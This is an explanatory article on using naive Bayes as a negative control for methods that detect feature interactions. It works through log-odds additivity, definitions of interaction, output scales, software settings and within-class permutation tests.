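# Naive Bayes as a control for methods that detect feature interactions

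## What naive Bayes computes and why it can serve as a control

A classifier is a rule that assigns a case to one of several classes. In machine learning, a computer usually learns the rule from examples whose classes are already known. The rule's inputs are called attributes or features; for a patient, they might be age, blood pressure and current drugs. Some classifiers weigh each attribute separately, while others also respond to combinations. For example, one drug may raise the predicted risk only when the patient also takes another. This kind of joint effect is called an interaction. Researchers often want to know about interactions for their own sake. *Interpreting Classifiers through Attribute Interactions in Datasets* (Henelius, Puolamäki and Ukkonen, 2017) mentions drug safety, where the aim is to find drugs that do harm together, and genetics, where it is to find associations between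 variants at single positions in the DNA.

Exclusive or (XOR) is the clearest case. The class is 1 when exactly one of two binary attributes equals 1. If the four combinations of values are equally common, neither attribute alone helps predict the class, because half the cases belong to each class whether that attribute is 0 or 1. Together, the two attributes determine the class completely. Jakulin and Bratko use XOR in *Analyzing Attribute Dependencies* to show how badly a classifier can fail when it collects evidence from one attribute at a time.

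An interaction detector is any method that reports which attributes a classifier uses jointly. A simple rule such as XOR can be read directly, so researchers build detectors for models that are too complicated to read, such as random forests (which pool the votes of many decision trees) and support vector machines (which separate the classes by a boundary that may curve in complicated ways). Nobody knows the correct answer for such a model, so nobody can check the detector's report against it. Henelius and colleagues ran their detector, ASTRID, on a support vector machine that sorted people into Republicans and Democrats by their yes-or-no positions on 16 issues. ASTRID put nine of the issues, mostly matters of military, foreign, economic and social policy, into one interacting group. This grouping sounds reasonable, but that doesn't show it is correct, because a wrong grouping of political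 issues could easily sound reasonable too.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that several families of methods for explaining neural networks can produce plausible-looking but misleading explanations of networks with random weights, which have not learned anything. The title refers to a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. Using the standard analyses of the time, they found brain regions that predicted social emotions.

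### Negative and positive controls

The salmon is a negative control, a test case in which a sound method should find nothing. A detector also needs positive controls, in which a sound method should find a known effect, because a detector that never reported an interaction would pass every negative control.

*Phantom Evidence* (2026), a paper on false positives in science that uses generative AI, expresses the strength of evidence as the probability of a finding when the effect is real divided by its probability when the effect is not. Positive controls measure the numerator of this ratio, and negative controls measure the denominator. Suppose a detector reports an interaction for 90% of the models that have one and for 60% of those that do not. The ratio is 1.5, so an analyst who thought an interaction was as likely as not should move only from 50% to 60% after a positive report. If the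 detector reported an interaction for only 5% of the models without one, the ratio would be 18 and the analyst could move to about 95%.

A good negative control lacks the effect and resembles the real case in everything else. *Phantom Evidence* warns that researchers can't always build one, because it may be impossible to remove the effect without changing something else. It also asks them to state exactly what their control lacks. Naive Bayes comes fairly close to the ideal control for an interaction detector, which would learn from the same data as the opaque model, take the same attributes and return the same kind of output, but never combine two attributes.

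### From Bayes' rule to a sum

Write $Y$ for the class and $x = (x_1, \dots, x_p)$ for the values of $p$ attributes. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a class once the attributes are known:

$$P(Y=y \mid x) = \frac{P(Y=y)\,P(x \mid Y=y)}{P(x)}$$

The prior $P(Y=y)$ is easy to estimate, as the share of training cases in each class. The likelihood $P(x \mid Y=y)$ is the hard part. Twenty binary attributes have 1,048,576 combinations of values, and a full model needs a probability for nearly every one of them in each class. Naive Bayes avoids this by assuming conditional independence: within each class, knowing one attribute says nothing about another. The likelihood then splits into a product with one factor per attribute, and twenty probabilities per class are enough:

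$$P(Y=y \mid x) \propto P(Y=y)\prod_{k=1}^{p} P(x_k \mid Y=y)$$

With two classes it is convenient to divide the expression for class 1 by the expression for class 0. The factor $P(x)$ is the same for both and cancels. Taking the logarithm turns the products into sums, and the result is the log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of one class divided by that of the other:

$$\log\frac{P(Y=1 \mid x)}{P(Y=0 \mid x)} = t_0 + t_1(x_1) + \dots + t_p(x_p)$$

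Here $t_0$ is the logarithm of the prior of class 1 divided by the prior of class 0, and $t_k(x_k)$ is the term for attribute $k$:

$$t_k(x_k) = \log\frac{P(x_k \mid Y=1)}{P(x_k \mid Y=0)}$$

*Discriminative classification with generative features* (Terner, Petersen and Wang, 2025) derives the rule in this form. The classifier chooses class 1 when the total is positive and class 0 when it is negative. The total has one term for the prior and one for each attribute, and no term contains two attributes. With more than two classes, the log-odds of any pair is a sum of the same form.

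A model is additive if its output is a sum of terms that each depend on one attribute. Breheny's lecture slides on nonparametric statistics describe naive Bayes as equivalent to an additive logistic regression model with "no interactions". Jakulin and Bratko describe it as "voting", in which each attribute contributes its evidence about the class without regard to the others, and the classifier adds up the contributions. Naive Bayes is additive even when its probabilities are poorly estimated, because a poor estimate changes the size of a term but cannot make the term depend on a second attribute. The only requirement is that no estimated probability is zero, since its logarithm would be infinite.

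### What the terms look like

For an attribute with a few discrete values, the term is a small lookup table that lists, for each value, the logarithm of the ratio of its probability in class 1 to its probability in class 0. When the attribute is binary, the table has two entries, and a straight line passes through any two points, so the term is linear in $x_k$. Terner and colleagues give its slope as the log-odds of $x_k = 1$ in class 1 minus the log-odds of $x_k = 1$ in class 0.

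For a continuous attribute, probability densities take the place of probabilities. A common choice is a Gaussian (bell-shaped) density for each class, with mean $\mu_1$ and standard deviation $\sigma_1$ in class 1, and $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ in class 0. The term is then

$$\log\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma_1} - \frac{(x_k-\mu_1)^2}{2\sigma_1^2} + \frac{(x_k-\mu_0)^2}{2\sigma_0^2}$$

If the two standard deviations are equal, the $x_k^2$ terms cancel and the term is linear in $x_k$, with slope $(\mu_1-\mu_0)/\sigma^2$. If they differ, the term is quadratic. For example, if both classes have mean 0 and the standard deviation is 2 in class 1 and 1 in class 0, the term is $-0.693 + 0.375x_k^2$. This favours class 0 near 0 and class 1 at both extremes, much as very low and very high body temperatures both suggest illness.

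The curve depends on a single attribute, however complicated it looks. An interaction would appear as a product of two attributes. Suppose two attributes each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in both classes, with a correlation of 0.5 in class 1 and 0 in class 0. A model that took the correlation into account would have the term $0.667\,x_1x_2$ in its log-odds. Naive Bayes cannot include this term because it treats the attributes as independent within each class.

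### A worked example

Let class 1 have a prior probability of 0.2, and let there be two binary attributes. Each equals 1 with probability 0.8 in class 1 and 0.2 in class 0, independently within each class. With natural logarithms, the prior term is $\log(0.2/0.8) = -1.386$. An attribute with the value 1 adds $\log(0.8/0.2) = 1.386$, and one with the value 0 subtracts the same amount. Multiplying out the probabilities instead gives the same totals:

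| Attributes | Class 1 | Class 0 | Ratio | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.128 | 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.032 | 4 | 1.386 |
| (1,0) or (0,1) | 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.032 | 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128 | 1/4 | −1.386 |
| (0,0) | 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008 | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512 | 1/64 | −4.159 |

Changing the first attribute from 0 to 1 raises the log-odds by 2.773 whether the second attribute is 0 or 1, so the two attributes do not interact on the log-odds scale. Probabilities and yes-or-no labels need separate treatment. To represent XOR, the same change would have to raise the log-odds when the second attribute is 0 and lower them when it is 1, which no sum of one-attribute terms can do.

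Naive Bayes trained on XOR data therefore makes no use of the interaction in the data and cannot tell the classes apart. Each attribute equals 1 in half the cases of either class, so every term is $\log(0.5/0.5) = 0$ and the log-odds are 0 for all four combinations.

### Three statements about independence

Three statements are easy to confuse, but each can be true or false regardless of the others: that the model assumes conditional independence, that the data satisfy it, and that the attributes are independent overall.

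Every naive Bayes classifier's formula treats the features as independent given the class, whatever the data. Real data usually do not satisfy this assumption, and Terner and colleagues call it a strong one that generally fails in practice. *Quantifying and Visualizing Attribute Interactions* gives an example from census records in which the class is a person's salary. Education, years of education and occupation are related even among people in the same salary class, and a learner that assumes conditional independence ignores these relationships.

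The log-odds from naive Bayes are a sum of one-attribute terms even when the attributes are not conditionally independent. Suppose the second attribute in the worked example is an exact copy of the first. Within class 1, both then equal 1 in 80% of cases, whereas conditional independence would require 64%. Naive Bayes estimates its probabilities one attribute at a time, and those are still 0.8 and 0.2, so the log-odds in the table do not change. For (1,1), the correct value is now 0, since the copy adds no evidence and a single 1 exactly offsets the prior. Naive Bayes still gives 1.386 because it counts the same evidence twice.

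Good accuracy does not show that the data satisfy the independence assumption either. *Induction of Selective Bayesian Classifiers* (2013) reports that many of the domains where naive Bayes does well appear to contain significant dependencies. Stephens, Flores Huerta and Ruíz Linares (2017), in *When is the Naive Bayes approximation not so naive?*, likewise find its robust performance "somewhat puzzling" given so strong an assumption. But dependencies can cause errors. The 2013 paper describes a concept on three attributes that naive Bayes learns easily. Adding one redundant attribute makes the classifier misclassify one of the eight possible instances, however many training cases it gets.

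Overall independence is a separate property, because it ignores the classes. In the worked example, each attribute equals 1 with probability 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. If the two were independent overall, both would equal 1 with probability 0.32 × 0.32 = 0.1024, but the actual probability is 0.128 + 0.032 = 0.16. The class links them, because a 1 on the first attribute raises the probability of class 1 from 0.2 to 0.5, which raises the probability of a 1 on the second attribute from 0.32 to 0.5. An analyst who saw only this correlation might expect a detector to report the pair, although the data satisfy conditional independence exactly. In XOR, by contrast, the two attributes are independent overall, but within either class each one determines the other.

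Naive Bayes combines its inputs according to its independence assumption, even when the data contain many dependencies. This makes it a candidate for a negative control on such data.

### Where the control comes from, and what it is good for

*Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance* (Ojala and Garriga, 2010) studies two tests that compare a classifier's performance on real and shuffled data. The first shuffles the class labels to test whether the classifier has found real class structure. The second shuffles each attribute separately within each class. This keeps each attribute's distribution in the class but breaks the links between attributes, so a classifier that uses those links should do worse on the shuffled data.

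Henelius, Puolamäki and Ukkonen (2016), in *Finding Statistically Significant Attribute Interactions*, point out that the test with within-class shuffling rests on the same fully factorised distribution that naive Bayes assumes. They extended the test to groupings, which divide the attributes into sets and keep interacting attributes together, and ASTRID searches for the finest grouping that leaves accuracy intact. In the 2017 paper they tried ASTRID on artificial data with one interacting pair. Naive Bayes did equally well under every grouping, and Henelius and colleagues remarked that it does not exploit interactions "(as expected!)". This passing remark already contains the idea of the control, because the detector gave the result they expected from the naive Bayes formula.

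Henelius and colleagues treat this behaviour as a drawback in their 2016 paper. They wanted to learn about the structure of the data, and they call naive Bayes "a poor test statistic" for that purpose because any grouping passes whether or not the data contain an interaction. The same insensitivity to interactions makes naive Bayes useful for testing the detector.

People usually run a detector to learn about a model other than naive Bayes, such as whether a random forest combines age and blood pressure in predicting a disease. Suppose the detector reports that it does, and then reports the same pair for a naive Bayes classifier trained on the same patients. Joint use cannot explain the naive Bayes report, so something else must have produced it, perhaps the correlation between age and blood pressure or chance variation in a small sample. The same thing may have produced the report on the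 forest. The forest might still combine the two attributes, but the control has shown that the detector's report is weak evidence that it does.

Other additive models could also serve as the control. Jakulin and Bratko list logistic regression, linear discriminants and support vector machines with linear kernels among the classifiers that add up evidence in the same way. Smart Bayes, the classifier that Terner and colleagues propose, multiplies each naive Bayes term by a weight learned from the data. It is also additive unless the user adds interaction terms. It was often more accurate than naive Bayes in their experiments, so it could be a closer stand-in for a strong model. Plain naive Bayes is attractive because, for discrete attributes, anyone can compute every term from a table of counts. The analyst then knows how much each attribute contributes to a prediction and that no two attributes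 interact in the log-odds.

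## Deciding what counts as an interaction and which output to examine

Naive Bayes has no interactions in that no term of its log-odds contains two attributes. But researchers also define interactions in other ways, and several common tools examine probabilities or predicted classes instead of log-odds. Under some combinations of definition and output, the attributes of a naive Bayes classifier do interact, and a detector that finds these interactions is correct. Anyone who runs the control therefore has to choose a definition and an output before looking at the result.

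### Dependence within a class

Henelius and colleagues define interaction through the distribution of the attributes. Two attributes interact if, for some class $y$,

$$P(x_1, x_2 \mid Y=y) \neq P(x_1 \mid Y=y)\,P(x_2 \mid Y=y)$$

This is class-conditional dependence. Conditional mutual information measures its strength in bits:

$$I(X_1;X_2 \mid Y) = \sum_{x_1,x_2,y} P(x_1,x_2,y)\,\log_2\frac{P(x_1,x_2 \mid y)}{P(x_1 \mid y)\,P(x_2 \mid y)}$$

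The measure is zero when conditional independence holds and positive otherwise. It is zero in the worked example with a prior of 0.2, and would be 0.722 bits if the second attribute were a copy of the first. For XOR it is 1 bit, because within either class each attribute determines the other.

All of this concerns the data, and a classifier may or may not exploit the dependence. Naive Bayes never does, and sometimes no classifier could. *Quantifying and Visualizing Attribute Interactions* mentions two attributes that depend on each other while the class is unrelated to either. For example, if a coin toss decided the class, height and shoe size would be strongly dependent within each class but useless for predicting it. Henelius and colleagues first describe interacting attributes informally, as carrying complementary information and being jointly needed for prediction. Height and shoe size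 don't fit that description here, although they meet the formal definition.

### Non-additivity

The other common definition concerns a function, regardless of how the data are distributed. According to *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (2021), a function has an interaction among a set of attributes if it cannot be written as a sum of functions that each leave out one of them. Likewise, according to *Function Trees* (2024), if two attributes do not interact, the function is the sum of one part that does not depend on the first attribute and another that does not depend on the second.

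If both attributes are binary and any others stay fixed, four outputs settle the matter. Their mixed difference is

$$\Delta = f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0)$$

$\Delta$ is the effect of changing the first attribute from 0 to 1 when the second is 1, minus the same effect when the second is 0. If $f$ is a sum of one-attribute terms, every term cancels and $\Delta = 0$. Conversely, if $\Delta = 0$, then $f(1,1) = f(1,0) + f(0,1) - f(0,0)$, so $f$ is such a sum. The detector in *How does this interaction affect me?* (2020) tests pairs of attributes with four corner points of this kind.

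For attributes with many values, the mixed difference must be zero for every choice of corners to rule out an interaction. For example, the function that returns $x_1 + x_2$ when the sum is positive and 0 otherwise isn't additive. With corners at 0 and 1, its mixed difference is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, which doesn't reveal the interaction. With corners at −1 and 1, it is 2 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 2.

### A linear classifier that exploits a correlation

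The two definitions can give different answers for the same classifier. Suppose two equally common classes have Gaussian distributions, with mean (1,0) in class 1 and (−1,0) in class 0. Within each class, both attributes have standard deviation 1 and their correlation is 0.8. This is an instance of a model that *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) uses to study explanation methods.

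The second attribute has the same distribution in both classes, so on its own it gives no information about the class. It still helps because it is correlated with the noise in the first. When $x_2 = 1$, the noise in $x_1$ averages 0.8, and a classifier can subtract that average. The quantity $x_1 - 0.8x_2$ still has mean 1 or −1 depending on the class, but its standard deviation is only $\sqrt{1-0.8^2} = 0.6$.

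A suppressor variable is an attribute that improves prediction without being predictive on its own. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure changes with age, a model may need age to correct the reading. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) describes the limiting case, in which $x_1$ is a signal plus a disturbance and $x_2$ is the disturbance alone, so $x_1 - x_2$ equals the signal.

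In the Gaussian example the log-odds of the best classifier are the inverse of the covariance matrix times the difference between the means, applied to the attributes:

$$\log\frac{P(Y=1 \mid x)}{P(Y=0 \mid x)} = 5.56\,x_1 - 4.44\,x_2$$

The logarithm of each class's density contains the product $x_1x_2$, but the coefficient is the same in both classes, so the product cancels in the log-odds. The log-odds are therefore additive, and their mixed difference is 0 for any corners. Yet this classifier depends on the correlation for much of its accuracy. It errs when the remaining noise exceeds 1/0.6 = 1.67 standard deviations in the wrong direction, which happens in 4.8% of cases. Naive Bayes gives $x_2$ no weight, so its log-odds are $2x_1$, and it errs in 15.9% of cases.

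A detector that looks for the use of class-conditional dependence should report the pair for the best classifier, and a detector that looks for non-additivity should not. Naive Bayes can serve as a negative control for both kinds of detector. Logistic regression is also additive, and with enough data it would learn the weights 5.56 and −4.44. It could serve as a negative control for a test of additivity, but on these data it would be a poor one for a method that breaks the links between attributes.

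The cancellation occurs only if the attributes depend on each other in the same way in both classes. When the correlation is 0.5 in class 1 and 0 in class 0, the best log-odds contain the product term $0.667\,x_1x_2$ shown earlier. If the attributes are conditionally independent, however, the best log-odds are always additive. A flexible model can still learn an interaction from such data, but only by departing from the best rule.

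### Interaction gain

Jakulin and Bratko measure how much more two attributes reveal about the class together than separately. Their interaction gain is

$$I(X_1;X_2;Y) = I(X_1,X_2;Y) - I(X_1;Y) - I(X_2;Y)$$

where $I(X_1;Y)$ is the information, in bits, that the first attribute gives about the class, and $I(X_1,X_2;Y)$ is the information that both give together. In XOR each attribute alone gives 0 bits and the pair gives 1, so the gain is 1 bit. Jakulin and Bratko call this a positive interaction. If the second attribute duplicates the first, the pair gives no more than one attribute does, and the formula subtracts the same information twice. With the probabilities of the running example, one attribute gives 0.182 bits, so the gain is −0.182, a negative interaction.

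One of their medical datasets contains both kinds of interaction. Attribute A removes 78% of the uncertainty about the class and attribute B removes 76%, but they share 75 percentage points, so B adds only 1 point to A. Attribute D removes only 16% on its own, but its positive interaction with A adds 6 points, so A and D together remove all the uncertainty.

The gain also equals the conditional mutual information minus the ordinary mutual information:

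$$I(X_1;X_2;Y) = I(X_1;X_2 \mid Y) - I(X_1;X_2)$$

When data fit the naive Bayes assumption perfectly, the first part of this form is 0, so the gain is 0 or negative. In the running example, the class makes the two attributes dependent overall, with mutual information of 0.049 bits, and the gain is −0.049. *Quantifying and Visualizing Attribute Interactions* states that conditional independence always rules out a positive gain. (An earlier passage in the paper has "nonnegative", which contradicts the paper's own formula.) An analyst who ranks pairs by the absolute value of the gain, as Jakulin and Bratko do in one of their diagrams, would list a pair that satisfies conditional independence exactly.

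For the correlated Gaussians, the first attribute alone provides 0.486 bits of information about the class, the second provides none, and the pair provides 0.824. The interaction gain is therefore about +0.34 bits, even though the best classifier is additive. Interaction gain is conceptually closer to class-conditional dependence than to non-additivity, but it differs from both.

Negative gains are common in practice. In each of 26 datasets, Jakulin and Bratko combined the most strongly interacting pair of attributes into one before training naive Bayes. Combining the pair with the largest positive gain improved the predicted probabilities in nine datasets, four of them artificial, while combining the pair with the most negative gain improved them in seven, all natural. In one artificial dataset, combining the positively interacting pair cut the mean squared error of the probabilities from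 0.175 to 0.012.

Shapley values divide a prediction among attributes. Interaction indices based on them give a single signed number, and *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) objects that this number can hide what produced it. A negative interaction may mean that two attributes substitute for each other, or that one switches the other off. The paper points to methods that report synergy, redundancy and independence separately. *InstaSHAP* (2025) likewise separates synergistic from redundant interactions when the inputs are correlated.

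Redundancy of this kind can appear even in the log-odds of naive Bayes, if a detector averages over the data in a particular way. Take a case in the running example with both attributes equal to 1, and define the pair's effect as

$$m(\text{both}) - m(x_1) - m(x_2) + m(\text{neither})$$

Here $m$ is the average log-odds when the detector is given the attributes in brackets and averages over the rest. Given both, the value is 1.386. Among cases whose first attribute is 1, half have a second attribute of 1 and half have 0, so the average is 0. Over all cases it is −2.384. The effect is 1.386 − 0 − 0 − 2.384 = −0.998. If the detector instead draws the missing attribute from its overall distribution, ignoring its link to the given one, $m(x_1)$ is −0.499 and the effect is exactly 0.

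*Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (Langbein, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) describes the same choice, calling averages that ignore the dependence "true to the model" and averages that respect it "true to the data". A control meant to show whether the model combines attributes should use the first kind. A report of −0.998 under the second kind correctly describes redundancy in the data, and an analyst should not count it as a failure.

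### Log-odds, probabilities and labels

Even with the definition fixed as non-additivity, the answer changes with the output. In the running example, the same classifier gives the following values:

| Output | (1,1) | (1,0) or (0,1) | (0,0) | Mixed difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 1.386 | −1.386 | −4.159 | 0 |
| Probability of class 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.015 | 0.415 |
| Predicted label | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

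Changing either attribute from 0 to 1 adds 2.773 to the log-odds. Probability is an S-shaped function of the log-odds, flat at the ends and steep in the middle, so the first change raises the probability by 0.185, from 0.015 to 0.2, and the second raises it by 0.6, to 0.8. The label is 1 only when both attributes are 1, which is a logical AND, and no sum of one-attribute terms can reproduce that.

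Changing the prior alone can change the mixed differences of the probability and the label, while that of the log-odds stays at 0. At a prior of 0.8, the mixed difference of the probability is −0.415, and the label becomes a logical OR, with a mixed difference of −1. At a prior of 0.05, the classifier always predicts class 0, so the label shows no interaction, but the probability still has a mixed difference of 0.360.

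With equal priors, the three probabilities are 1/17, 1/2 and 16/17, which are symmetric about one half. Each change raises the probability by the same 0.441, so the mixed difference is 0. Someone who tested a detector only on this example could wrongly conclude that probabilities are as safe as log-odds. The labels wouldn't help either, because (1,0) and (0,1) are exact ties and the result depends on how the software breaks them.

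Definitions based on accuracy have a similar weakness. *Detecting Feature Interactions from Accuracies of Random Feature Subsets* (Ioerger, 1999) defines attributes as interacting when a learner trained on all of them is more accurate than expected. The expected accuracy comes from training the learner on separate subsets of the attributes and combining the predicted labels as if they were independent within each class. Ioerger remarks that this essentially equates interaction with non-independence.

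Naive Bayes provides a counterexample, because its attributes can interact by this definition even though they are conditionally independent and the log-odds are additive. If the prior in the running example is lowered slightly to 0.19, to avoid a tie, naive Bayes always predicts class 0 from either attribute alone, so the expected accuracy of the pair is 81%. With both attributes, it predicts class 1 for (1,1) and is right in 89.9% of cases. Each attribute alone provides useful evidence about the class, but not enough to change the predicted label.

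### The dispute over scale

There is a reasonable case for taking interactions in probabilities seriously, because people act on the probabilities and decisions they receive. Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues (2024), in *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?*, imagine two people who learn that one more unit of some attribute multiplies their odds of a bad outcome by 5. Alice's risk rises from 0.1 to 0.357, and Bob's from 0.25 to 0.625. If 0.5 is the threshold for high risk, only Bob crosses it. The attribute's effect on each person's risk depends on everything else that went into their score. In a study with 36 participants, Dervovic and colleagues found that even skilled readers could not reliably use the coefficients of small logistic models to work out what the models would do.

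Langbein and colleagues make a related argument about models of the time until an event, such as death. The standard Cox model is additive in the logarithm of the hazard (the momentary risk of the event). Langbein and colleagues prove that the hazard itself and the probability of survival both contain interactions, even when the attributes are independent. Doctors read those two quantities, so Langbein and colleagues want methods that measure the interactions in them.

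The opposing view is that such interactions are a product of the link function, the formula that connects a model's sum to the quantity it predicts. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) defines an additive model as one whose expected output is a sum after the link function has been applied, so a model can be additive even if its sum has a curved relationship with the probability. In *Package {hstats}*, the manual for a tool that measures interactions, Mayer (2025) fits a model with a logarithmic link and no interaction terms. He finds no interactions on the link scale and "interactions everywhere" on the original scale.

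If the aim is to learn how a model combines evidence, the effect of the prior supports this second view. Moving the prior from 0.2 to 0.8 reverses the sign of the interaction in the probability without changing how the classifier uses either attribute. The interaction in the probability is therefore a poor guide to how the classifier uses the attributes together, though it may still be an excellent guide to what will happen to Alice and Bob.

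To get round the problem, Dervovic and colleagues replace the S-shaped curve with a straight line cut off at 0 and 1, so that each attribute adds a fixed amount to the probability. On their credit datasets, accuracy fell very little and the quality of the probabilities fell somewhat more. But the cut-off also introduces non-additivity. In the running example, their formula gives 0.767 for (1,1), 0.233 for (1,0) and a negative number for (0,0), which the cut-off raises to 0. The mixed difference is 0.300, not much below the original 0.415.

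A broader definition by Jakulin and Bratko helps to sort out these cases. Under it, there is no interaction if the evidence for a class equals $v(e_1 + e_2 + \dots)$, where each $e_k$ depends on one attribute and $v$ is some "voting function". As written, this is too broad, because even XOR qualifies as having no interaction, with $v(0) = v(2) = 0$ and $v(1) = 1$ applied to $x_1 + x_2$. If $v$ may never decrease as its input grows, XOR no longer qualifies, as it didn't for the log-odds. The probability from naive Bayes still does, and so does logical AND, with a $v$ that jumps from 0 to 1 between 1 and 2. The amended definition picks out interactions that no change of scale can remove, and on two-class problems naive Bayes has none of them in any of its three outputs.

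Log-odds are the best choice for a control whenever the detector accepts them, because the correct interaction value is then 0 for every prior and every dataset. If the detector will later examine another model's probabilities, the control has to use probabilities too, or it tests the wrong procedure. The analyst should then compute the correct value from the naive Bayes formula, as in the table above, and compare the detector's result with that value instead of 0.

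### Three or more classes

With more than two classes, "the log-odds" is ambiguous. The log-odds of one class against another are still a sum of one-attribute terms. The log-odds of one class against all the others are not, because the denominator of the odds is a sum of products, and the logarithm of a sum does not split into separate terms. Take three equally common classes and two binary attributes that are independent within each class. Each attribute equals 1 with probability 0.8 in class A, 0.2 in class B and 0.5 in class C.

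| Attributes | A | B | C | log(A/B) | log(A/(B+C)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 2.773 | 0.792 |
| (1,0) or (0,1) | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.941 |
| (0,0) | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.25 | −2.773 | −3.102 |
| Mixed difference | | | | 0 | −0.429 |

The attributes are independent within B and within C, but not within the two combined. A case from the combined group with a 1 on the first attribute probably belongs to C, which makes a 1 on the second attribute more likely. An output that compares A with the combined group therefore includes this dependence.

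Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2018) show in *Axiomatic Interpretability for Multiclass Additive Models* that adding the same function of an attribute to every class's score leaves all the predictions unchanged, so only comparisons between classes have a fixed meaning. For one three-class problem, they draw six sets of curves, some rising and some falling, that all belong to models with identical predictions.

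Pairwise comparisons can also mislead. Zhang and colleagues trained an additive model on US births in 2011, with survival and 11 categories of cause of death as the classes. Relative to survival, the curve for every cause fell as birthweight rose towards 3,000 grams, and a medical expert asked why the causes did not differ more. The actual probabilities did differ, with the smallest babies having a lower risk of dying in accidents. The ratio of two classes' probabilities is the right quantity for checking whether a detector reports interactions that don't exist, but it does not show how likely either class is.

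### What to extract from software

In the Python library scikit-learn, the method `predict_joint_log_proba` returns $\log P(y) + \log P(x \mid y)$ for every class, according to *sklearn.naive bayes.GaussianNB*. For naive Bayes, each class's column is additive, and the difference between two columns is the pairwise log-odds, which is the quantity to give to a detector.

The similarly named `predict_log_proba` needs more caution. Debian's *naive_bayes.py*, an older copy of the library's source code, shows that it subtracts $\log P(x)$, which depends on all the attributes at once, from every class's score. This term cancels when an analyst subtracts one column from another, but it remains in any single column. In the running example, the column for class 1 has a mixed difference of −1.179, compared with +0.415 for the probability itself. Converting the output of `predict_proba` back to log-odds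 works for two classes unless the computer rounds a probability to exactly 0 or 1, which makes the log-odds infinite.

Detectors differ in which output they examine by default. PiML, a Python toolbox, computes a measure of interaction strength called the H-statistic from predicted probabilities unless the user sets `response_method` to `decision_function`, according to SelfExplainML's *Hstats (Friedman’s H-statistic)*. In Mayer's example, the same kind of statistic uses the link scale unless the user chooses the original scale. Two people could therefore run an H-statistic on the same additive model with default settings and reach opposite conclusions about whether its features interact.

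By default, SHAP, a library that computes Shapley values, leaves the model's output as it is. Setting its `link` option to `logit` gives explanations in log-odds, described in its documentation as "more naturally additive", but SHAP still averages probabilities and converts the averages afterwards. For the case (1,1) in the running example, the average probability over the data is 0.2 with neither attribute known, 0.392 with one known and 0.8 with both. In log-odds these become −1.386, −0.439 and 1.386, and the pair's effect is 0.878 instead of 0. It is safer to pass SHAP a function that already returns log-odds and keep the default `link`.

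With three or more classes, the same option compares one class against the rest. Seldon's *KernelSHAP*, part of the documentation for another explanation library, recommends `link='logit'` for classifiers that output probabilities, and a worked example from Seldon uses it to classify wines into three classes. Applying the logit to a single class's probability gives the same odds that were not additive in the example above.

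The table gives the correct answers for naive Bayes, or for data that fit its assumption, with values from the worked examples.

| Definition | What to examine | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Class-conditional dependence | Data that satisfy conditional independence | 0 |
| Class-conditional dependence | Naive Bayes trained on any data | Makes no use of the dependence |
| Interaction gain | Data that satisfy conditional independence | 0 or negative (−0.049) |
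| Non-additivity | Log-odds of two classes | 0 |
| Non-additivity | Probability | Usually not 0 (0.415) |
| Non-additivity | Predicted label | Depends on the prior (1, logical AND) |
| Non-additivity | Log-odds of one class against several | Usually not 0 (−0.429) |

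## Running the control on methods that shuffle attributes within classes

Naive Bayes cannot use links between attributes, so breaking those links should make no difference to it. Three procedures break them by shuffling attributes within each class: Test 2 of Ojala and Garriga, GoldenEye and ASTRID. They differ in which rows they shuffle, whether they retrain the classifier and what they measure, and these differences determine whether naive Bayes passes. ASTRID gives the expected result every time, but Test 2 and GoldenEye can report interactions for a naive Bayes classifier whose log-odds contain none.

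### Why retraining leaves naive Bayes unchanged

A dataset of six rows and three binary attributes is small enough to work through each procedure by hand. Class 1 contains the rows 110, 101 and 011, and class 0 contains 001, 010 and 100. Each attribute equals 1 in two of the three rows of class 1 and in one of the three rows of class 0. The classes are equally common, so the prior adds 0 to the log-odds of class 1. An attribute with the value 1 adds $\log\frac{2/3}{1/3} = 0.693$, and one with the value 0 subtracts the same amount. Naive Bayes therefore predicts class 1 when at least two attributes equal 1, and it classifies all six rows correctly.

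Shuffling each column separately among the rows of class 1 could give 111, 110 and 001. The rows are different, but every column still contains two 1s and one 0. Naive Bayes trained on these rows estimates the same probabilities as before, so it is the same classifier.

This holds for any dataset. Write $n$ for the number of training rows, $n_y$ for the number in class $y$, and $n_{k,v,y}$ for the number of rows in class $y$ where attribute $k$ has the value $v$. For discrete attributes, naive Bayes estimates

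$$\hat P(Y=y) = \frac{n_y}{n}, \qquad \hat P(x_k = v \mid Y=y) = \frac{n_{k,v,y} + a}{n_y + aV_k}$$

where $V_k$ is the number of values attribute $k$ can take and $a$ is a small constant, often 1, that keeps the estimates away from zero. Permuting column $k$ among the rows of class $y$ changes the order of its values but not how often each one occurs. The counts $n_{k,v,y}$ therefore stay the same, and so do $n_y$ and $n$. Every estimate is a function of these counts, so every term of the log-odds is unchanged.

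The same argument applies to continuous attributes. A Gaussian naive Bayes classifier uses only the mean and standard deviation of each column within each class, and neither depends on the order of the values. The argument also holds when some columns share the same permutation, because each column is still permuted within the class.

The retrained classifier therefore gives the same prediction as the original for any row. If the test rows also change, its predictions on them can change too.

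### Test 2

Test 2 begins with a classifier's error on the original data. The analyst then shuffles every column separately within each class, in the training and test rows alike, trains the classifier again and measures its error on the shuffled data. After $k$ repetitions, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : e(D_i) \le e(D_0)\}}{1 + k}$$

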